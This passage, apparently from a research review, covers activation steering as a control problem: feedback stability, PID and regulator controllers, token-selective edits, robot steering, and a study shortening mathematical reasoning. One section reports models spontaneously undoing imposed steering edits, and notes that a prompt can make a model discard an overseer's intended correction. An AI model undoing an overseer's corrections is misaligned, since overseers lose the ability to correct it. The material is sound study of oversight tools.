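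This bound is linear only if u stays fixed as the task gets longer, meaning an expert could recover from any single mistake with limited damage. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u grows with T and the bound becomes quadratic again. The program must also be able to learn the right actions in the situations its own actions lead to, or ε will stay high.

The quadratic bound describes a worst case, and a different analysis can avoid it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) considers a learner that minimises log loss, the average negative log probability of the expert's actions. With n complete demonstrations and a deterministic expert, the learner's distribution over whole sequences differs from the expert's by at most

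2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ, measured by the squared Hellinger distance. |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and these must include the expert's. The length of the task does not appear. Language models also train on log loss, but human writers are not deterministic, so this result does not apply directly to ordinary text.

Compounding errors do not explain every failure on a long task. Robots often perform better when they carry out several planned actions before using new observations, possibly because fewer decisions leave less room for errors to compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) concludes that missing information about the past mattered more than compounding error in a simulated furniture task. More training data and human corrections only modestly reduced the best number of actions to take before using new observations. Giving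 the robot access to more of its past did more to remove the advantage of acting without new observations.

### Edited states outside the training data

Activation edits can create a similar mismatch, because researchers usually fit probes and steering vectors to activations from unedited text. The words the model writes after an edit may move its activations further from that data. Probe readings then become less reliable, and the steering vector may push too far or in a direction that no longer has the intended effect.

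As a remedy, the overseer could borrow from DAgger and generate text with the edits switched on, resample the outcomes from the states the model reaches, and refit the probe and vector to those states. Each new vector would change the states again, so the overseer would have to repeat the process. This could take a long time, because resampling is slow.

The linear bound would not automatically apply here, because it relies on an expert who can give the right action in any situation, whereas resampling only estimates what the model will do next.

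### Recovery from an imposed edit

A model can also undo an edit on its own. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain various subjects while boosting an unrelated feature at every generated token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the researchers boosted a feature for body positions. It first discussed standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. Its new explanation still included a stray reference to Snell's law, a rule from optics.

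Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of steered answers, and the new attempt was better than the first in 3.8% of all steered answers. The other four models improved on their first attempt in less than 1% of steered answers. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers. The count misses any return to the subject that the model did not announce in words. Recovery was most common at moderate steering strengths, because stronger steering made the text too repetitive to repair.

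To find out what triggered the restarts, the researchers gave the off-topic text to an unsteered copy of the model as the beginning of its answer. This copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. In a matched comparison with steering still on, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved it. The off-topic text alone was therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering made recovery less likely.

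After a brief edit, the model, like the unsteered copy, continues from changed words with no further steering. It may therefore abandon out-of-place content more readily than under constant steering. The comparison is imperfect because a real edit would leave altered entries in the attention cache, while the unsteered copy had an ordinary cache.

The researchers also examined why answers stayed on topic after a restart even though steering continued. Across 447 cases, steered text with no helpful opening scored 8.7 for relevance, text that followed an on-topic opening scored 30.4, and text the model wrote after its own restart scored 54.5. The on-topic opening thus accounted for roughly half of the improvement. The wording of the model's correction may explain the rest, or internal mechanisms may help it resist the steering. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced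 successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8% of answers, while switching off random features did not reduce them.

When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8%, a larger effect. Such an instruction could help a model recover from a harmful edit, but it could also undo a correction the overseer wanted to keep, and McKenzie and colleagues note that the model cannot distinguish one from the other. They tested only edits toward subjects irrelevant to the prompt. A correction that suits the prompt would leave fewer out-of-place words to trigger a restart.

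## Feedback during generation and the conditions for stability

An overseer who is unsure whether an edit will last can reread the state after each sentence and adjust the next edit. This feedback can correct unforeseen errors, but it can also introduce errors if the gain is wrong or the sensor is poor.

### Feedback in the toy model

The toy model needs one more term:

e(k + 1) = a e(k) + w − bK[e(k) + v]

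As before, e is the deviation, *a* is the share of it that survives each sentence, and w is a constant disturbance. The overseer sees e(k) + v, where v is the sensor bias, for example from a probe that always reads half a unit too high. The gain K converts this reading into an edit, and b is the effect of an edit of size 1. Collecting the terms in e(k) gives

e(k + 1) = (a − bK)e(k) + w − bKv

The loop is stable if a − bK lies between −1 and 1, which means

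a − 1 < bK < a + 1

With a = 1.05 and b = 1, K must lie between 0.05 and 2.05. A smaller gain removes less than the 5% that each sentence adds. A larger one overshoots the target by more than the original error. Setting e(k + 1) equal to e(k) shows where a stable loop settles:

e* = (w − bKv) / (1 − a + bK)

The table uses a = 1.05, b = 1 and w = 0.1. With these values, text generated without feedback would drift further and further from its target.

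| Gain K | a − bK | Steady error, v = 0 | Steady error, v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.22 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.42 |
| 2 | −0.95 | 0.05 | −0.46 |

With an unbiased probe, a higher gain leaves a smaller error, although at K = 2 the text swings from one side of the target to the other and takes many sentences to settle. With a biased probe, a higher gain moves the text towards −0.5, where the probe reads zero. At K = 1 the probe reads 0.08, so the text appears to be close to the target when its true error is −0.42. The overseer could not detect this from the probe's readings alone and would need a second measurement, preferably of the text itself.

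Delay narrows the range of safe gains. If each reading arrives one sentence late, perhaps because the overseer is waiting for resampled completions, the correction depends on e(k − 1) instead of e(k). A deviation that multiplies by λ at each step then has to satisfy

λ² − aλ + bK = 0

Both solutions have absolute values below 1 only if a − 1 < bK < 1, so K must now lie between 0.05 and 1. A gain of 1.05 would remove a deviation in one step if the reading were immediate. With the delay, a new deviation of 1 becomes 1.05, 0.05, −1.05, −1.15, −0.11 and then 1.09 in the absence of disturbance or bias, and the swings keep growing. With a delay of two sentences, the upper limit on K falls to about 0.60.

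The overseer also has to know b. If an edit has twice the expected effect, the safe range for K halves. Braun found that steering vectors pushed the wrong way on about a third of questions. In the toy model, b is negative in those cases, so any positive gain adds to the deviation. With b = −1 and K = 0.5, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.55 with each sentence.

### Keeping a feature inside a band

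Most feedback controllers for language models work across layers, so they can read and change an activation several times before the model picks a token. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) trains a linear probe at each controlled layer to score a feature such as toxicity. The user chooses a range of acceptable scores, and the controller makes the smallest edit to the activation that brings the score into that range.

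Let ζ = W · h + c be the probe's reading of activation h. Amo Alonso and Pavone write the edit as

- u = (ζ_max − ζ) W/‖W‖² if the reading is above the band
- u = (ζ_min − ζ) W/‖W‖² if the reading is below it
- u = 0 otherwise

For example, let W = (3, 4) and c = 0, with a band from 0 to 5. The activation (2, 1) has a reading of 10, so the edit is −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8). The new activation, (1.4, 0.2), has a reading of 5. Unlike the projected edits that Herbster and colleagues tested, this edit stops at the nearest edge of the band and can correct a reading that is too high or too low.

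The method guarantees that the edited reading falls inside the band and that no shorter edit would put it there. Cheng and Amo Alonso call this control, and reserve "steering" for methods that push the activation in a direction without ensuring where it ends up. Their guarantee covers the activation, and extends to the text only if the probe at each layer captures how the finished text will score, an assumption they describe as rather strict. If a probe measures the wrong thing, its reading can stay inside the band while the text goes wrong, as happened with the biased loop.

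Cheng and Amo Alonso report that the method changed the intended property while maintaining text quality in experiments on toxicity, sentiment and the choice between English and Spanish. The controller solves a separate problem at each layer, so an edit at layer 10 does not account for how layer 11 will change it. Amo Alonso and Pavone suggest coordinating the edits across layers as the next step.

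### PID steering

In the PID steering of Nguyen and colleagues, the edit at layer ℓ is the sum of a proportional term for the current error, an integral term for past errors and a derivative term for the latest change:

u(ℓ) = K_P r(ℓ) + K_I [r(0) + … + r(ℓ − 1)] + K_D [r(ℓ) − r(ℓ − 1)]

where r(ℓ) is the difference of means at that layer between texts with and without the desired behaviour.

An integral term would remove the steady error that a constant disturbance causes in the toy model, because the sum keeps growing until the reading reaches zero. It would not correct a biased probe, because the reading reaches zero at e = −v and the integral term would hold the text there instead of at e = 0.

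To analyse stability, Nguyen and colleagues describe how the average error changes from one layer to the next. Each layer multiplies the error that remains after the edit by a matrix, then adds a disturbance. Let M be the most that this matrix can stretch a vector, q the most that it can stretch one after the proportional correction, and h the size of the integral gain. They prove that errors stay bounded under bounded disturbances if

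q + Mh < 1

For example, with M = 2 and q = 0.8, the integral gain must be below 0.1. Under this condition, the integral term cancels the part of a constant disturbance that edits can reach. There are also proofs that a suitable derivative gain preserves stability and that the derivative term does not increase the first overshoot.

They checked these predictions on Qwen2.5-3B and on an untrained model with 150 layers. Proportional control left a persistent error. Adding the integral term removed the error but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced. On 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, PID steering lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.5% in Gemma2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% in Llama3-8B. The best competing method reached 0.7% and 1.2%, and its differences from PID steering are about as large as the variation between runs.

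Nguyen and colleagues call their design closed loop, but *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) describes it as "effectively yielding an open-loop solution" because it computes its control signals in advance. The disagreement depends on what r(ℓ) measures, which is a difference between averages over training prompts. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues used for toxicity, the average at each layer already includes the effect of edits at earlier layers, so feedback shapes the steering vectors while the researchers build them. During generation, though, the model receives the same vectors whatever its current activations are, so the design is open loop for an overseer who wants to correct the text as it is being written.

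### A regulator that plans across layers

Skifstad and colleagues built two controllers that do read the current activation. One is an online version of PID steering. The other is a linear quadratic regulator, which also anticipates what later layers will do to an edit. The name describes the method: it treats each layer as a linear map and minimises a sum of squared deviations and squared edits. The regulator takes four steps:

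1. At each layer ℓ, take the difference of means between desired and undesired examples. Call its direction d(ℓ) and its length μ(ℓ).
2. Approximate each layer by its Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in every output number for a small change in every input number.
3. Work backwards from the last layer to find the gain matrices K(ℓ) that minimise the total cost.
4. During generation, read the last token's activation at each layer and add

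u(ℓ) = [λμ(ℓ) − d(ℓ) · h(ℓ)] K(ℓ)d(ℓ)

The user sets λ, which determines how strongly the activation should express the feature. The term in brackets is the error in the current activation, so the intervention is feedback during generation.

Planning edits across layers can work better than making a single edit at the last one. Suppose a deviation of 1 grows by 5% at each of two remaining layers, and the goal is to minimize the sum of the squared edits and the squared final deviation. A controller that edits only at the last layer does best with an edit of 0.55, which leaves a deviation of 0.55 and gives a sum of 0.61. The regulator makes edits of 0.37 and 0.36, which leave a deviation of 0.36 and give a sum of 0.39.

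Computing Jacobians for every token would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute the gains once and reuse them. This relies on a layer's Jacobian being similar across inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity in Gemma-2-2B reached about 0.8 in early and late layers, even for unrelated prompts, but was only around 0.5 in the middle layers for prompts on the same subject. This is a weakness because steering often works best in the middle layers.

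They also prove a bound on the deviation δ(ℓ) from a reference path through the layers:

‖δ(ℓ)‖ ≤ ‖Φ(ℓ, 1)‖ ‖δ(1)‖ + Σ ‖Φ(ℓ, i + 1)‖ [‖ε(i)‖ + L(i)‖δ(i)‖²/2]

The sum runs over the layers before ℓ. Φ is the combined effect of the controlled layers in between, ε(i) is how far the reference path fails to follow the real model, and L(i) measures how curved layer i is. Errors from the linear approximation therefore fade if the controlled layers shrink deviations enough, and accumulate otherwise. The bound held in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, with L estimated from samples. The proof assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation from the reference path, but the steering rule responds only to the part along d(ℓ).

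The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations in their tests, which again used prompts that tend to elicit toxic text.

| Model | Unsteered | PID steering | Online PID | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | not tested | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Reading the current activation made little difference on the two smaller models. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the original PID steering did not reduce toxicity, while the online version reduced it by more than 80%. The online version also uses a different error signal, so feedback may not explain the whole improvement. The regulator did best on every model, but it only slightly outperformed online PID on the largest.

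The regulator also had drawbacks. In Gemma-2-2B, it raised the perplexity of the text from 9.0 to 12.3. In Qwen-2.5-32B, it lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 83% to 75%, while raising the score on a truthfulness test built on common misconceptions from 55% to 85%. The truthfulness score is the product of the model's truthful and informative rates.

The regulator's plan ends at the last layer of the current token. Skifstad and colleagues apply the regulator again to each new token, but for simplicity they ignore how the chosen token will affect later ones. They suggest treating the random choice of tokens as a disturbance in a longer plan.

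### Choosing which tokens to edit

A controller that works across tokens can use the text so far. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strength of each edit fixed and chooses only which tokens to edit, within a budget such as 20% of them. Editing a token already on target adds little and can still damage the text.

Their main method, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), measures each token's alignment s(t) with the desired behaviour. This is the activation's projection onto the steering direction, in standard deviations from its typical value. With a target of s*, the rule is

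f(t) = s* − s(t)

F(t) = (1 − β)F(t − 1) + βf(t)

p(t) = p₀ + κ_P f(t) + κ_I F(t)

Here f(t) is the current shortfall and F(t) is a running average of recent shortfalls. The method limits p(t) to between 0 and 1, then edits the token with that probability. The researchers adjust p₀ until the share of edited tokens matches the budget.

The paper uses κ_P = 1, κ_I = 0.2, β = 0.2 and s* = 0.75. Suppose p₀ is 0.1 and the current alignment is 0.55, a shortfall of 0.2. If the running average of the shortfall was 0.5 because recent tokens fell short, the probability of an edit is 39%. If it was −0.5 because they exceeded the target, the probability is 23%. With β = 0.2, the average covers roughly the last five tokens, about the length of a phrase.

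Eshraghi and colleagues prove stability for a simplified model of the text's response:

s(t + 1) = φs(t) + (1 − φ)s₀ + g m(t) + noise

m(t) is 1 if the method edits the token and 0 otherwise, g is the effect of an edit, s₀ is the usual alignment without edits, and φ is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next token. Writing c = φ − gκ_P, the average shortfall settles and its random variation stays bounded if

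0 ≤ c < 1 and 0 ≤ gκ_I < (2 − β)(1 + c)/β

The quantity c plays the same role as a − bK in the toy model. If φ = 0.8 and g = 0.3, c is 0.5 and gκ_I is 0.06, far below its limit of 13.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some gains that violate it are also stable.

The proof assumes that the response is linear and that p(t) never reaches 0 or 1. It also assumes that φ is below 1, so unedited text returns to its usual alignment. This excludes text in which errors compound, as they do in the toy model with a = 1.05. The theorem shows that the controller will not destabilise text that would otherwise have settled, but it does not show that the controller can stabilise text that is diverging from its target.

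Even in the simplified model, a shortfall remains:

f* = [(1 − φ)(s* − s₀) − gp₀] / [1 − φ + g(κ_P + κ_I)]

With the same φ and g, s₀ = 0 and p₀ = 0.2, the shortfall is 0.45 without feedback, 0.18 with the proportional term alone and 0.16 with both terms. The integral term discounts old errors, so it can reduce the shortfall but not remove it, whereas an ordinary integral would keep growing until the shortfall disappeared. This comparison holds p₀ fixed, but the researchers recalibrated it for each setting in their experiments, so the formula doesn't predict which method will work best within a given budget.

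Experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B compared CLABS with a memoryless method that edits the least aligned tokens, and with methods that choose tokens at random or where the model is uncertain. The goal was to reduce toxicity or induce fear or sadness. Separate classifiers scored the text, so the results do not depend on the controller's own readings. At the smallest editing budgets, CLABS and the memoryless method changed behaviour two to three times as much as choosing tokens at random or by uncertainty. With about half the tokens edited, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the emotional shift from editing every token.

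The evidence for memory is weaker. CLABS had its clearest lead over the memoryless method at small budgets, and the two converged at larger ones. When AI judges compared Gemma's steered and unsteered answers to ordinary instructions, the results were slightly worse for CLABS than for the memoryless method:

| Share of tokens edited | CLABS preferred to unsteered | Memoryless preferred to unsteered | Perplexity, CLABS / memoryless |
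|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 22.8 / 23.1 |
| 50% | 56.2% | 57.1% | 23.9 / 24.5 |
| 80% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 26.5 / 27.8 |

These preferences come from GPT-5 mini. The differences are within the reported uncertainty, so the two methods are about equal on this test. Editing every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2, and both methods kept the text far more fluent than that. In a test on shorter texts, the full controller reduced toxicity more than a version with only the proportional term, which suggests even five tokens of memory help somewhat. No text in these experiments was longer than 256 tokens.

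### Direct measurement in robots

Sensor bias is less of a problem for a robot, because a controller can measure the position of its arm directly. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, edited OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They tried to make a simulated arm move higher or faster by changing the activations of ten neurons. A PID controller set the strength of the edit from the difference between the target and the measured height or speed:

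α(t) = K_P e(t) + K_I [e(0) + … + e(t)] + K_D [e(t) − e(t − 1)]

with α limited to between 0 and 20.

The robot completed 71% of its tasks without steering. A fixed edit of strength 20 reduced this to 27% when used to control height and 2% when used to control speed. Under PID control, the robot completed 71% and 72.5% respectively, but the controller hardly changed the property it was meant to control. The table shows average speeds in centimetres per second for four sets of tasks, with a target of 30.

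| Tasks | Unsteered | Fixed strength 20 | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 11.3 | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| Goal | 14.0 | 14.5 | 13.9 |
| Object | 14.2 | 10.2 | 14.7 |
| Spatial | 17.5 | 11.9 | 17.6 |

The results for height were similar. Even the strong fixed edit, which was supposed to raise the arm's average height, lowered it in all four sets. In the toy model, this corresponds to a b close to zero or negative, and an accurate sensor cannot make up for an edit that does not have the intended effect. On a different set of tasks, PID control did raise the average speed, from 16.9 to 18.9, while success rose from 40% to 46%.

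Babu and colleagues also trained a controller by reinforcement learning, with rewards for both the steered property and task success. The robot's success rate rose to 74% when steering height and 76% when steering speed, both higher than without steering. The controller needed separate training for every task, and the robot's average speeds were close to those without steering. The gain in success may therefore come more from the reward for finishing the task than from better control of height or speed.

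### Optimal control of the whole text

All these controllers respond to present or past errors, and only the layer regulator and the trained robot controller plan ahead. A controller for a long report would ideally choose each edit for its effect on the finished text. Amo Alonso and Pavone present this as an optimal control problem. The cost is the final text's distance from the target plus the squared size of all the edits. The value function V(s, k) is the lowest expected cost from step k to the end, starting from state s, and the best edit is

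u*(s, k) = −∇V(s, k)

In other words, the controller should move the state in the direction that reduces the expected future cost fastest.

To compute V, the controller must determine how every possible partial text would turn out if all later edits were the best available. Resampling is simpler because it only estimates what to expect with no further edits. With ten possible edits at each of 50 paragraph breaks, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of edits, even before counting the random choices of tokens. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that an exact solution is generally intractable, and that the gradient of V is undefined or unreliable in the space of tokens and their embeddings.

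Amo Alonso and Pavone discuss one way around this, a model called Manta-LM. Its developers trained an autoencoder to represent text in a smoother space, then trained a second network to approximate the optimal correction in that space. In a graph that Amo Alonso and Pavone reproduce, the average error of ordinary token-by-token generation rises early and then levels off. The error of a discrete diffusion model, which refines a whole text over many steps, falls slowly. Manta-LM's error falls fastest and ends at about a tenth of the error of either of the other two.

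Amo Alonso and Pavone regard this as direct evidence for control over the full horizon. But Manta-LM is a separately trained model that generates text in a different space, so its lower error could also come from its training or its representation of text. The graph does not show what would happen if an overseer edited the activations of an existing language model. The error is also a numerical distance, which may be a poor measure of whether an argument is sound. Finally, Manta-LM works towards a fixed kind of target, and Amo Alonso and Pavone leave goals that a user specifies during generation to future work. An overseer who notices halfway through a report that its conclusion is wrong would need to specify such a goal.

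## A tested case of repeated edits in long mathematical reasoning

In *VERS*, Ihor Vitenko used a simpler, open-loop method to edit reasoning that ran to thousands of tokens, far longer than the passages in Eshraghi and colleagues' tests. Models that reason before answering often find an answer and then check it repeatedly. Vitenko tried to reduce this checking by changing, at each paragraph break, what the model was about to write.

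### From 35 predicted doubts to one direction

Vitenko first trained a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that turns activations into text explanations and back, for one layer of Qwen3-1.7B. The last paragraph of each explanation predicts what Qwen will write next. The word "Wait" appeared in 44% of explanations before paragraphs that began with it, compared with 2% before paragraphs that showed no doubt.

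Vitenko built the steering vector from one correct solution to a competition problem. In that solution, 35 paragraph breaks were followed by self-doubt, starting with a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". At each of these breaks, Vitenko replaced the last paragraph of the explanation with the same text, a prediction that the solution would continue with something like "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows." As with the "mouse" edit, Vitenko then subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one to get the change to make.

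Vitenko scaled the 35 differences to the same length and averaged them into a single direction. Strength is again relative to the length of the activation, so a vector added at strength 1 is as long as the activation. The main experiments on this model used strength 1 at every paragraph break in the reasoning after the first 256 tokens, whether or not a doubt was coming.

Directions built from other solutions were nearly parallel to each other and shortened answers about as much. The wording of the replacement text mattered more than the choice of solution, since five paraphrases gave directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.75. The autoencoder's reconstructions explained only 30% of the variance on reasoning, compared with 63% on web pages and chats. Vitenko did not test whether the explanations were necessary, and the reconstructor might have produced a similar direction from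 handwritten texts about checking and continuing.

### A single edit at a single break

Before averaging anything, an overseer would want to know whether a single edit does what its text describes. Vitenko took 200 correct solutions and chose two paragraph breaks in each, one before an ordinary paragraph and one before a paragraph starting with "Wait". At each break, the model received one edit of strength 0.25, built from the explanation for that break. The text of a "doubt edit" predicted a sentence such as "Wait, let me double-check that", and the text of a "continue edit" predicted the next step. The percentages show how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

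| Edit | Before "Wait" | Before an ordinary paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 8.8% |
| Random vector of the same length | 94.1% | 6.5% |
| Continue edit | 74.2% | 6.5% |
| Doubt edit | 96.7% | 35.1% |

The doubt edit produced doubts where few would otherwise have appeared, and the continue edit removed some that would have appeared. The random vector did neither, so the effects must depend on the content of the edit. The activation at the paragraph break therefore behaves like a planned state, at least for the opening of the next paragraph.

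The continue edit left about three-quarters of the doubts in place. Vitenko kept the strength low because stronger control edits also suppressed doubt, so this test cannot show that the edit's wording still explains its effect at a strength of 1.

### Tokens saved and accuracy lost

The main tests used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH-500, a harder set with five levels of difficulty. For comparison, Vitenko tried random vectors applied at the same strength and in the same places, a prompt asking for a concise solution without repetition, and a difference-of-means vector built without the autoencoder. Each table cell gives the tokens saved and the change in accuracy in percentage points. The middle column covers 997 GSM8K questions that the model had solved in all four earlier attempts.

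| Method | All 1,319 GSM8K questions | 997 easy GSM8K questions | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged edit | 45.8% / −0.82 | 42.9% / −0.78 | 31.3% / −3.05 |
| Concise prompt | 34.9% / −0.09 | 37.0% / −0.55 | 23.9% / −1.75 |
| Difference of means | not tested | 26.8% / −0.30 | 20.1% / −1.45 |
| Random vectors | not tested | −18.9% to 0% / −0.2 to +0.1 | −7.6% to −5.2% / 0 to +0.35 |

The random vectors made answers longer or left their length unchanged, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the shorter answers under steering. The concise prompt, however, achieved most of the reduction in length on the easy questions. On the other 322 GSM8K questions, it raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while steering left accuracy about the same. An overseer who only wants shorter answers to school problems may not need to edit activations.

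The edit also did more than remove words like "Wait". In an earlier test, the averaged edit and the difference-of-means vector each removed about 90% of doubt paragraphs, but the averaged edit shortened the median reasoning by 55% and the vector shortened it by 27%.

Vitenko then used linear maps to transfer the direction to Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. With the strength tuned for each model, steering with it cut token use by 30% to 35% on 400 other MATH questions and lowered accuracy by less than one point. These models already answered about 98% or more of the questions correctly, so the test gives little evidence about problems they find hard.

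### Other ways to shorten reasoning

Vitenko compared the 1.7B model's edit with three published approaches on the same 400 questions. One bans words that express doubt. SEAL adds a steering vector that contrasts paragraphs of calculation with paragraphs of reflection. DEER tries out a short answer whenever the model writes "Wait", and ends the reasoning if the model is confident enough.

| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy change |
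|---|---|---|
| Averaged edit, strength 1 | 32.2% | −3.1 |
| Averaged edit, strength 0.5 | 29.8% | −1.6 |
| Word ban at paragraph openings | 24.8% | −2.6 |
| Word ban everywhere | 30.5% | −5.1 |
| SEAL, tuned | 18.6% | −1.8 |
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.9 |

Halving the edit's strength kept most of the savings and about halved the loss in accuracy. At that strength, the edit saved more than SEAL or the ban at paragraph openings, with no clear difference in accuracy. DEER saved more than the full-strength edit, with a similar loss in accuracy. In one problem about an ellipse, the ban at paragraph openings removed every English expression of doubt, but the model kept checking its answer in Chinese.

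DEER stops the reasoning, whereas the edit changes how it continues. To compare them, Vitenko let the model reason until it gave the same answer at four breaks in a row, then continued from the same text in different ways. Stopping there and writing an answer lowered accuracy by 3.9 points compared with normal reasoning. Continuing with the edit cut the remaining reasoning from 2,388 tokens to 588 and changed accuracy by −0.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to +2.7). An answer that has stopped changing may still be wrong, and the shortened reasoning apparently allowed the model to correct it.

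Stopping can work better if the signal tracks correct solutions instead of stable ones. In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise from activations when a model had completed its first correct solution. Stopping there shortened answers by 28% to 77%, and accuracy was at least as high as the unmodified models' in 22 of 25 tests. Every answer had a limit of 8,192 tokens, though, so some of the benefit may come from finishing before the limit.

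Even stopping each solution at its best point would add little accuracy. In Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, a hypothetical rule that did this using the correct answers gained only 1.8 points for a 1.5B model and 2.5 for a 7B model. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) similarly reports that cutting wasted reasoning does not reduce how often a model abandons a correct answer. Shortening the reasoning therefore mainly saves computation.

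### Stability over a long answer

Repeated edits could wear off, or build up in the attention cache until the text deteriorates. Vitenko looked for both effects in answers to 120 questions, adding a closely related direction at every break, about 36 times per answer. The table shows the share of paragraphs that opened with doubt.

| Position in the answer | Unsteered | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
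| Paragraphs 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Paragraphs 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Paragraphs 11–20 | 39.0–40.7% | 0.0–0.3% | 41.5–42.9% |
| Paragraphs 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| Paragraphs 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect was as strong around the 50th paragraph as at the start. The lower rows include only long answers. But an answer in which doubt returned would probably have been longer, so this selection should have made a fading effect easier to see. Steered text became less repetitive as it went on, and its paragraphs stayed about the same length.

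These figures show that late edits work as well as early ones. Because there is a new edit at every paragraph break, we can't tell from them whether any single edit lasts.

A second test isolated the effect that the edits have through the cache. Vitenko took 789 steered answers to hard questions, 1.93 million tokens in all, and ran each through the model twice with the words held fixed, once with the edits and once without. The edits raised the probability of the token immediately after an edited break by a median factor of 793. They could affect all other tokens only through the cache. The median probability of those tokens did not change, and for 99.1% of them the probability changed by less than 20%.

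So the edits worked almost entirely through the words that came right after each break. But Berg and Kaiser found that altered cache entries changed a later choice in five of seven models. Vitenko's test may have missed a similar effect for two reasons. Many tokens in a calculation are nearly certain whatever the cache contains, so their probabilities can change little. The remaining 0.9% also amounts to about 22 tokens per answer, and a single token can sometimes decide the outcome.

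### Why sparse edits may help

Vitenko suggests that the edits may not have built up because paragraph breaks made up only about 3% to 5% of the tokens in the 120-question test. Other experiments make this plausible. For example, fixed addition caused repetition in Herbster and colleagues' longer conversations. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) used a similar fixed-text comparison in models that describe images, and found that constant steering changed the probabilities of many tokens unrelated to the errors it was meant to prevent.

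However, dense edits do not always cause damage. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) steers the model at every generated token, but first removes from the steering vector the variation that the target concept shares with other concepts. This method maintained the intended behaviour and fluent text over 20 turns of conversation, while other steering methods drifted.

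Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, also edited activations at every generated token, in 14 layers of a 30B Qwen3 model. They removed 30% of each activation's component along a direction for reflection, rather than adding a fixed vector. This reduced token use on MATH-500 by 21.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, with no repetition loops. Removing the whole component caused loops in 1.1% of answers. On a set of science questions, adding a fixed vector in the same layers made the reasoning 28% longer.

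A cleaner direction or an edit that adapts to the activation may therefore matter as much as spacing. Vitenko did not add the same direction at every token, so the study does not show how much each factor matters. It also tested only Qwen3 models on mathematics.

### A steady effect and wrong answers

The edit removed about 90% of doubt paragraphs on the easy GSM8K questions and 89% on MATH-500, but it cost roughly four times as much accuracy on MATH-500. In control terms, the method kept the amount of doubt low and stable, but nothing in it measured whether the answer was right. On MATH-500, the loss grew from zero at the easiest level to 8.2 points at the hardest. It was also substantial on 128 competition problems:

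| Model size | Unsteered accuracy | Accuracy change | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14.1% |
| 8B | 72.7% | −3.2 | 11.1% |
| 30B | 76.6% | −5.4 | 11.6% |
| 235B | 83.4% | −5.6 | 22.5% |

Halving the strength on the 1.7B model reduced the loss only to 5.6 points. The word ban at paragraph openings caused about the same loss, so the problem is not limited to activation edits.

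One likely cause is that hard problems need more checking. Even the solution used to derive the steering vector contained a useful doubt. The model had calculated an area of 624, noticed that the problem gave it as 288, and concluded that its coordinates were wrong. The averaged edit steers the model away from useful doubts like this one as well as idle ones.

Zhou and colleagues measured how well a model recovers from an inserted mistake when it keeps reasoning normally. Once a 1.5B model had a correct answer, they interrupted it with a false correction that named a wrong one. The model was right 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when it could continue reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the interruption. Vitenko did not test whether a steered model recovers from such a mistake.

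Edits that were too strong caused other failures. At a strength of 1, the 1.7B model switched to Chinese in 37% of its answers to the competition problems. At a strength of 2, the 235B model fell into loops, and 39% of its answers reached the token limit.

Reversing the direction produced more doubt, as expected. At a strength of 0.25, the reversed edit nearly doubled the number of doubt paragraphs, and at a strength of 1, more than half the answers reached the limit. But when Vitenko averaged doubt edits from the same 35 breaks, the resulting direction did not clearly increase doubt at any tested strength, even though single doubt edits had done so at ordinary breaks. The model may already have been about to express doubt at the 35 breaks, which would have left little for the edit to add.

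### Sparing the useful checks

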